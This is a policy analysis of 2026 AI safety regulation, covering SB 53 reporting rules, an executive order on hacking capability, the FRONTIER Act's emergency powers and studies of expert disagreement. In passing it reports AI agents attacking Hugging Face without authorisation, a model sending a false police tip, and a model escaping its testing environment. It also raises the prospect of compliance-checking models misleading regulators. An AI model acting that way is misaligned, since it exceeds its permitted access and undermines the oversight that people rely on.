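SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Its reporting duty covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has not said whether Haiku 4.5 is one. For smaller models, the statute only encourages developers to report.

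The two-month delay would probably have been lawful even if the tip had counted as an incident, because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers one. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped unless Anthropic had known about the tip sooner. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report late, or never, without missing a deadline, though it might breach its own framework if it had promised to monitor more closely.

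A law about catastrophes could reasonably leave out a single spam tip, but officials could use many such cases to learn how often models with internet access ignore restrictions, and whether newer models do so more or less often. They would have to start from these ordinary cases to forecast the extreme ones that SB 53 collects.

The European Code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, though lawyers could dispute whether the rules cover an experimental model that its developer has not released in Europe. Even under the Code, the false tip would probably not meet the standard of serious harm.

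### Evidence for a stricter law

In response to the summer's events, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies had to consider compulsory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown systems and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Newsom announced the next steps on 18 November, but these are still plans (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California has already passed an auditing law, SB 813, which creates government-approved auditors but does not require any developer to hire one.

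Advocates of evidence-generating policy had hoped for roughly this sequence. But the decisive information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account and investigators who had OpenAI's permission. SB 53's reporting system contributed little that the public can see.

A wider definition of an incident would help. If developers had to report every case in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's computers, the attack on Hugging Face would clearly count. The false tip still would not, because police tip forms are open to anyone. A rule covering every unintended action that affected an outsider would include the false tip, but a small state office would also have to sort through a very large number of trivial errors.

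Incident counts can also mislead, because the company that monitors its models most closely will find the most incidents, and so the most careful developer may look like the most dangerous. A wider definition of an incident would make this problem worse. A legislature that tied duties to the number of reports would reward companies for monitoring less, so it would first have to require a minimum standard of monitoring and let someone outside the company check it.

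Risk assessments are similarly weak evidence because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous automation of AI research differently, so an official who reads that a model from each company is below the threshold can't tell which is closer to the danger. A capability trigger in law would need the same test for every company. SB 53 does not require a common test, and it lets developers redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. However, they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so a later investigation could recover the evidence.

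Ziosi similarly concluded that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. In the summary due from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to combine the reports and remove the companies' names, so legislators may learn how many incidents qualified but not whose models caused them. They will not be able to treat a count of zero as evidence of safety, because the attack on Hugging Face would not have been counted.

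## Has any government tied duties to what a model can do?

To tie duties to a model's capabilities, a government would need a common test (which SB 53 lacks), an official to declare the result, and a duty that follows from it. In 2026, the United States government ordered such a test for hacking only and named the official, but it attached no duty to the result. Bills in Congress would create duties, but most of these would depend on the developer's size.

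The EU has gone a little further, because the European Commission can add a model to the AI Act's systemic-risk category based on its capabilities. But models still normally enter the category by crossing the compute threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Karnofsky had pointed out that such a model could also help defenders, and the programme let some of them use it first.

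In June, the research group Epoch AI checked the claim against public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A model that is good only at exploiting flaws is most dangerous just after someone announces a flaw, because attackers then know where to look and many users have not yet installed the fix.

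Seven months is longer than the six-month lead time a well-prepared government might manage. An official who relied on the trend to set a deadline for safeguards could have been too late because of this one model.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, within about two months of Anthropic's decision. The order provides for a capability threshold for hacking but for no other danger. It also provides for "trusted partners" to receive powerful models early so that they can protect important systems, much as Project Glasswing did. The timing and the resemblance both suggest that Mythos influenced the order.

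But the order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the order followed months of debate within the administration, and Breaking Defense (2026) described weeks of delay before the signing. Officials may therefore have been planning an order already, although the debate could also have started with Mythos in April. Mythos probably explains the order's timing and focus on hacking better than it explains why the administration wanted an order.

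### How the order works

The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure how well AI models can hack. They also determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government to check a model that is still under development.
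3. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which could happen well before the public gets it. Breaking Defense instead described the 30 days as coming before publication. A developer might give the government access for a month, then give banks and power companies access for another two months before selling the model to everyone. The order sets no minimum for either period, so a single day of government access would also comply.

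The order uses the extra time for defence. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies also had until 2 July to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. This approach suits defence against hacking because a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it within days. It would be much less useful against biological weapons, since a month's notice is rarely enough to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute one.

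No developer has to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. The NSA can test any model it can obtain, such as one already on sale, but the order does not oblige a company to hand over an unreleased one. Breaking Defense's statement that there was "no opting-out" of the NSA's oversight is therefore true only of models the NSA can obtain without the developer's help. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that disagreed with the NSA Director would have no appeal under the order, but could decline to cooperate.

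The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. By then, the kind of model that had probably prompted the order was widely available. On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### The case for a secret threshold

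Classifying the tests makes sense because a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains. Secrecy also helps keep the questions out of models' training data.

Companies cannot plan around a threshold they can't see. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that takes part may learn its score. Tech Policy Press pointed out that employees without a security clearance may still not be told.

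Foreign developers have another reason to stay away. Ropes & Gray noted that their own governments might object if they submitted a model to an American intelligence agency. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it can use unrepaired flaws in a rival's software for spying and so might sometimes prefer that a flaw found by a model not be fixed.

The agencies could keep the test questions secret and still publish a description of the threshold. For example, they might announce that a model is covered if it can break into a typical hospital's network without human help, and report each year how many models met that standard. Attackers would learn little from this, while developers could plan and outsiders could see if the threshold changed. Critics could compare the old and new wording when Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research, but nobody outside the government could do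 the same with the NSA's threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act

A different proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would impose obligations on developers in three tiers. Each tier would also owe the duties of the tiers below it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
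|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
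| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Pay a government-licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had kept its own promises. The licensed organisation, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether those promises were good enough. It would report at least once every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill also defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

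Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and might contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. A verifier who puts that chance at 1 percent would approve the safeguards, and one who puts it at 10 percent would not, even if they had read the same test results. The company chooses which licensed verifier to hire, so it could look for one that tends to give low estimates of risk. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, but that might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

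None of the three tiers depends on what a model can do. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and tests showed that it could disable a power grid, the Under Secretary could not bring the model under the act. The European Commission does have a comparable power.

New evidence about capability would still have some effect on the largest companies. If a verifier concluded that a model's "emergent" capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The developer would then have seven days to explain its response to the verifier. The Under Secretary would receive that response, with the verifier's opinion of it, within three weeks of the developer getting the report. This capability trigger is fast, but it mostly creates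 a duty to explain. A developer that failed to explain could owe up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the July text sets no similar delay for the limit on state laws. Unless Congress fixed this, California might have to stop enforcing companies' frameworks before the federal duty began.

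### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could also act on other information. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who would have no veto.

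The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The table shows the slowest timeline the bill permits if the developer asks for a hearing.

| Days after the order reaches the developer | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
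| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| About 135 | The final order ends unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and give the developer all the information behind it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picked, would also judge the dispute. No court could intervene before a final order, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. After a final order, a federal court in Washington could cancel it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for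 up to ten years.

The short time limits are a sensible response to uncertain evidence. A false alarm could keep a model off the market for at most 45 days unless the Secretary was prepared to defend a written finding. A real danger could keep it off for longer, since the Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days. Even so, 135 days is longer than METR's time horizons currently take to double, so rivals might overtake a company under an order. The Secretary could restrict those rivals too, but only by making a separate finding about their models.

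The bill's main weakness is that its trigger can be read two ways. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the disaster itself is not near. A model that could give effective help with a biological weapon might qualify as soon as its safeguards failed, before anyone had tried to misuse it. A company's lawyers would probably reply that "imminent" must mean an attack is about to happen. The literal reading makes the power work as a capability trigger, while the lawyers' reading would seldom bring it into force early enough to prevent anything.

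Published tests could settle some of these disputes in advance. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing a danger, the bill would require a technical assessment using those methods before a final order. But the July text does not require the Secretary to publish any. Without them, the Secretary would not have to prepare the assessment, and developers would not know what result would stop a release.

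The form of the orders suits if-then policy better than their trigger does. The Secretary could restrict particular users or uses, and could make a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. With a model like Mythos, an order might let approved companies use it to repair their software but forbid public access until the developer had installed filters against hacking. An order could also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. But if the developer had already published the model's weights, an order would do little about the copies.

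### The Senate draft and the November proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the draft in September. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

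The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. If the final text defines those models by what they can do instead of by computing power, the bill would come closer to a capability trigger than the FRONTIER Act does. The negotiators had not published any text, though, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Who runs the tests matters as much as the threshold, because an official who relies on a company's own tests can block only the models that those tests show to be unsafe.

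According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. A company that couldn't provide it would be in trouble even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous. Claude Opus 4's test results were inconclusive, so a rule that applied only after proof of danger would have required nothing of Anthropic, whereas such a demand would have made it justify its safeguards.

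The talks have not produced a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl that the senators had come close to an agreement before disputes with Anthropic held it up. The company wanted compulsory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to issue injunctions (orders to stop). Since Anthropic had recommended outside oversight of every developer, its objection suggests that companies may accept government assessment more readily than an open-ended government power to block them.

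Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has a narrower, bipartisan bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such an order is useful only if the shutdown works, whatever evidence triggers it. Requiring companies to build the switch in advance is therefore a low-burden way to prepare, which even people who think an emergency unlikely might accept.

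Two more proposals appeared on 19 November. Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of an updated version but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Small wording changes could matter a great deal, especially to the definition of imminent risk or the Secretary's choice about publishing methods. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the other proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs and her colleagues had released an outline rather than a bill, so they had not yet written the legal definitions that would determine what triggers the act's duties and how a company could contest a finding.

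None of these proposals is law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent the original FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and the bill was still there in early September. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed proposals from California and Congress on 23 November and reported that none had passed. It objected that they gave officials emergency powers without defining what evidence would justify using them. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

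### Duties that wait for cheap compliance

Legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have proposed that legislatures pass rules now whose duties would begin only when AI had made compliance cheap. This trigger would still depend on what AI can do, but on useful abilities, such as running safety tests, checking activity logs or drafting reports at little cost.

The simple model of precaution used earlier shows why a cost trigger might appeal to sceptics. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a precaution that reliably prevents it costs 1. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1 percent expects to lose only 0.1 without the precaution, so they would not pay 1 for it. If AI cut the cost to 0.05, the same person would gain from paying for it, even if they were no more worried than before. A cost trigger therefore does not require people to agree about the danger first.

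An evidence trigger could also make the FRONTIER Act's tiers less crude. Small developers are exempt from the act's audits even if their models are dangerous, most likely because audits are expensive. Congress could extend the audits to them once an agency found that the cost had fallen below, say, 1 percent of a typical small developer's budget.

But a low compliance cost doesn't directly measure danger. If models could hack long before they could audit, the duty would begin too late. Companies would also have an incentive to report high costs, so the agency would need to measure them independently. And AI can reduce only some of the costs. It might write a safety report for a few dollars, but a company that has to withhold a model for six months still loses six months of sales. O'Keefe and Frazier's idea therefore suits disclosure and testing rules better than a pause.

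Another problem arises if the company under inspection supplies the AI that checks its compliance. A model that would mislead its developer might also mislead a regulator, so people would still have to check some of its work. The cost of their time would limit how far compliance costs could fall.

### Planned in advance or prompted by events?

Washington's AI policy in 2026 was often reactive. The executive order followed Mythos. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a letter published by ARI (2026) in September, a coalition told senators that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts "demand a strong response" and asked for binding standards set by the government.

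However, the sponsors had drafted the FRONTIER Act before the attack, which then gave them a better argument for it. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, a supporter, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that it "wasn't a panic bill", because seven weeks had passed between the discussion draft and the introduced bill. That puts the draft in early June, well before the attack. Another statement from her office cited a model's escape from its testing environment that same week as the kind of incident the bill would make public.

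A forecast also helped move the Senate, which fits poorly with the theory behind evidence triggers. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that lawmakers had been "jolted awake" by a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a risk claim that can't be verified. The warning followed a summer of real incidents, which may have made senators more willing to listen, but the talks stalled within three weeks.

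A government reacting to one surprise can still set a rule for the next. Conditional regulation in the intended sense requires officials to decide, before a model exists, which finding will matter and what will follow from it. The executive order meets half of that standard, because it sets a threshold in advance for the next model with Mythos's abilities but lets the developer ignore the result. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a company would have to obey an order but can't know in advance which finding would lead to one. That power would still be conditional regulation by the definition used here, since a duty follows an official finding, but it would leave most of the hard decisions until the emergency.

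Congress could let the NSA's benchmark trigger an emergency order, but the bill's procedures would make this difficult. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an order, including any classified results. A secret benchmark also would not count as a published method, so it would not give companies the advance notice that one could provide. Congress would need to let lawyers or experts with security clearances examine the evidence on the developer's behalf.

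*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, comes closest to the original if-then idea. Government laboratories, security agencies and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards each level requires. The proposal follows the American system for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, which requires stricter precautions for more dangerous material. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place.

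The agencies would have six months to publish the scale. The known danger of a gram of plutonium would not change in that time, but AI time horizons would more than triple at the pace METR measured in November, so the agencies would have to define levels for models that nobody had yet tested. They could make the first version simple and revise it often, as companies do with their own frameworks, but Congress would then have to let them tighten the levels as well as relax them. The FRONTIER Act does not give the Under Secretary that power over its own thresholds.

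## Do these proposals win agreement between people who disagree about the risk?

Congress has not passed any of these bills, although advocates hoped that evidence triggers would make agreement easier. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky argued that people who think a dangerous capability will arrive soon would expect to get safeguards soon, while those who don't would expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

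Suppose the tests cost $5 million and the safeguards, required only if the capability appears, cost $500 million. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of the capability appearing within five years expects the commitment to cost $10 million on average. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance expects it to cost $305 million, but thinks the safeguards are worth the money. Both can sign because each expects to be proved right about whether the capability will appear.

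### Who the bargain leaves out

Karnofsky reached this argument while considering a much stronger policy. In 2023, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on making general AI models more capable and on building more of the hardware used to train them. He thought the pause, or a series of pauses separated by small advances, might reasonably last for decades. But too few people shared his views, and he feared that a partial pause might move research to other countries or end in a rush to catch up.

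He thought a conditional pause could attract a much broader coalition, including people who thought the danger was far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up with it, and people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. They would not have to agree that only his conditions could justify a pause. Once they accepted that society should prepare for a pause, they could revise the conditions later.

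The 2024 version of the argument describes only a disagreement about timing. The table applies the argument to the wider range of views Karnofsky had in mind in 2023.

| View of the danger | What the person expects to pay for | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Far off or imaginary | Tests | Cheap enough to accept |
| Real and soon, but safeguards will be ready in time | Tests and safeguards, with no delay | Acceptable |
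| Real and soon, but less serious than falling behind other countries | Tests, safeguards and perhaps a delay | A bad bargain |
| Real, soon and severe | Tests, safeguards and perhaps a delay | Worth the cost, but perhaps not enough protection |

The bargain doesn't win over people in the third row. They agree with the most worried group about when the capability will arrive, so they expect to bear the full burden, which they think is too heavy. An escape clause could persuade some of them, but it would also weaken the protection that the most worried people wanted.

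The agreement is also weakest once the capability appears, just when it is needed, because anyone who signed expecting never to have to carry out the commitment then has a reason to withdraw.

### Two Californian bills

Governor Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. The table compares the two bills' main provisions.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
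|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers submit them to the Attorney General | Large developers publish them and must follow them |
| Consequences | The Attorney General could hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
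| Which developers | Depends on the cost and computing power of their models | Depends on computing power and revenue |

The liability and shutdown rows follow the description of SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The two bills also had much in common. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the vetoed bill's safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

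Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but he vetoed the bill on three main grounds. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence if smaller ones proved equally dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

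SB 53 does little to meet the first two objections. It also selects developers by size, so most of the law could fail to cover a small company's dangerous model. Newsom had criticised this same gap. He may have cared less about crude limits on coverage once the duties were lighter, or the objections in his message may not have been decisive.

Newsom had a better answer to the third objection. After the veto, he convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and SB 53 followed the report's recommendations. The group's three leaders endorsed the law in the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom could therefore sign the second bill without conceding that he had been wrong to veto the first.

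Supporters of SB 1047 largely kept supporting Wiener. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had helped issue *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), both sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

Opponents changed their positions less. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI had resisted SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce had also resisted it, and said after the veto that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In September 2025, the chamber and two technology trade groups still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, and two other business groups opposed it outright, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer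 Protection (2025). The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

The State Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 before legislators added the disclosure rules, so the vote is not evidence of agreement on those rules. At that stage the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. The business groups objected after the bill began to impose duties on how developers manage risk.

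Legislators then made large concessions. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. SB 53 was therefore much less demanding, as well as a different kind of law. Its passage supports the claim that less demanding laws attract less resistance more strongly than it supports the same claim about evidence-based laws.

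Other circumstances had changed too. The Governor's Office cited the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive law, and by 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. With only two bills to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the design from the effects of these other changes. Neither bill named a capability and the safeguards it would require, so California never tested Karnofsky's bargain itself.

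California did test a related argument for disclosure. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic observed that people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and suggested that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. Under a disclosure law, both sides can leave the response until later, instead of settling it before the evidence arrives as they would under an if-then commitment.

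### Joint proposals

A business group may oppose a rule because of its cost, whatever its members think about the risk of catastrophe. Joint proposals by researchers with opposing forecasts are therefore a better test of whether different beliefs about the risk prevent agreement.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did after the veto. Two weeks later, they proposed four measures in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

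- A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan.
- It publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its argument that its models will follow those goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe.
- Employees who report extreme risks or breaches of the law get protection like that in SB 1047.

The first measure is structured like an if-then commitment, but the response is only an announcement. The announcement would still usually come earlier than SB 53's public reports. Ball and Kokotajlo allowed developers to keep their methods secret, and suggested that a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company. They also specified that no regulator would have to approve a developer's safety argument. Scientists could criticise a weak argument, but the developer could still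 release the model.

The two men did not need to settle their dispute about SB 1047, because disclosure is useful whichever forecast is right. They warned that an uninformed public might pass a harmful law or fail to act when action was needed. A sceptic might worry more about the harmful law, while Kokotajlo's side might worry more about the failure to act.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition for transparency that included Ball, Kokotajlo and Bengio. It also reported fears that companies would not have time to prepare adequate safeguards, in which case transparency might be the only way for outsiders to know how they were responding. Some members of the coalition therefore support disclosure as a modest first step, and others as a fallback in case stronger measures come too late.

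A larger agreement followed in 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly surpasses people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts gradual change like the change that followed electricity or the internet. These five and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, listed 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The table combines some of these points. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and at lower cost.

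| Subject | What both groups accepted |
|---|---|
| The next few years | AI will probably beat experts on most existing benchmarks but may still fail at everyday tasks. Strong AGI may not arrive this decade |
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet |
| Before strong AGI | AI will behave like a normal technology |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be a normal technology |
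| Alignment | Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems act on people's values, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned |
| Control | Current AI should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own |
| Disclosure | Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training |
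| Government | Officials need the expertise to track AI and evaluate models |
| Wider use | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good |
| Secret acceleration | A rapid, hidden improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it |

Some of these points go well beyond SB 53. The researchers supported regular independent audits, which California's legislators had just removed from their bill to meet opposition. Disagreement about catastrophe did not prevent these researchers, at least, from agreeing on audits. Industry's objections to cost and intrusion probably explain more of the legislators' decision.

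But the authors did not say which capabilities would oblige a developer to act, or which safeguards it would then have to adopt. They also did not say who would judge the evidence, when a developer should pause, or what a government should do if it discovered a secret acceleration.

Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to stating the "if" of an if-then commitment when they discuss strong AGI. They accept that their framework will have failed or lost its usefulness if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. But they do not expect anyone to create it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world. If they are right, a test before release could not detect it, and a policy triggered by it would take effect only after deployment.

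The two groups also expected similar benchmark results but disagreed about what they would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that a model could beat people on software benchmarks without being able to replace software engineers. "AI 2027" accepted this gap but treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI was to automating its own development. One group could therefore see a score as a warning when the other did not, so a tripwire based on that score would restart their argument.

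Kokotajlo never saw disclosure as a substitute for stronger measures, and his group, the AI Futures Project, continued to reject postponing action on risks that lack direct evidence. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against setting aside a category of "speculative risk" and against refusing to prepare for dangers that are not immediate. The group's later plan, "AI 2040", rests on a deal between the United States and China in which neither would have to trust the other to comply, according to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*.

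### What evidence would change their minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute had looked for shared evidence more systematically. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity by 2100 and 11 who were seriously worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants.

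*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a study of people who disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, including in video calls where they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

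The sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of the worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among officials and the public that spring, not to the debate. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

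Participants also helped produce about 250 ideas for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their forecasts. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Such a finding is close to a tripwire for loss of control.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
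|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if evaluators report it | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | 0.1% | About 23% |

The first row resembles Karnofsky's bargain, because the sceptics would expect safeguards to be required only one time in a hundred. The other rows show that the answer would settle little of the disagreement. For the median pairing of a sceptic with a worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the answer was expected to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

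In that pair, a sceptic called Blake put the risk at 0.2 percent and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9 percent. If evaluators reported the capability, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22 percent and Yael's to 30.5 percent, widening the gap. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would narrow. Most of the expected convergence comes from worried people lowering their estimates if nothing happens, and little from sceptics raising theirs.

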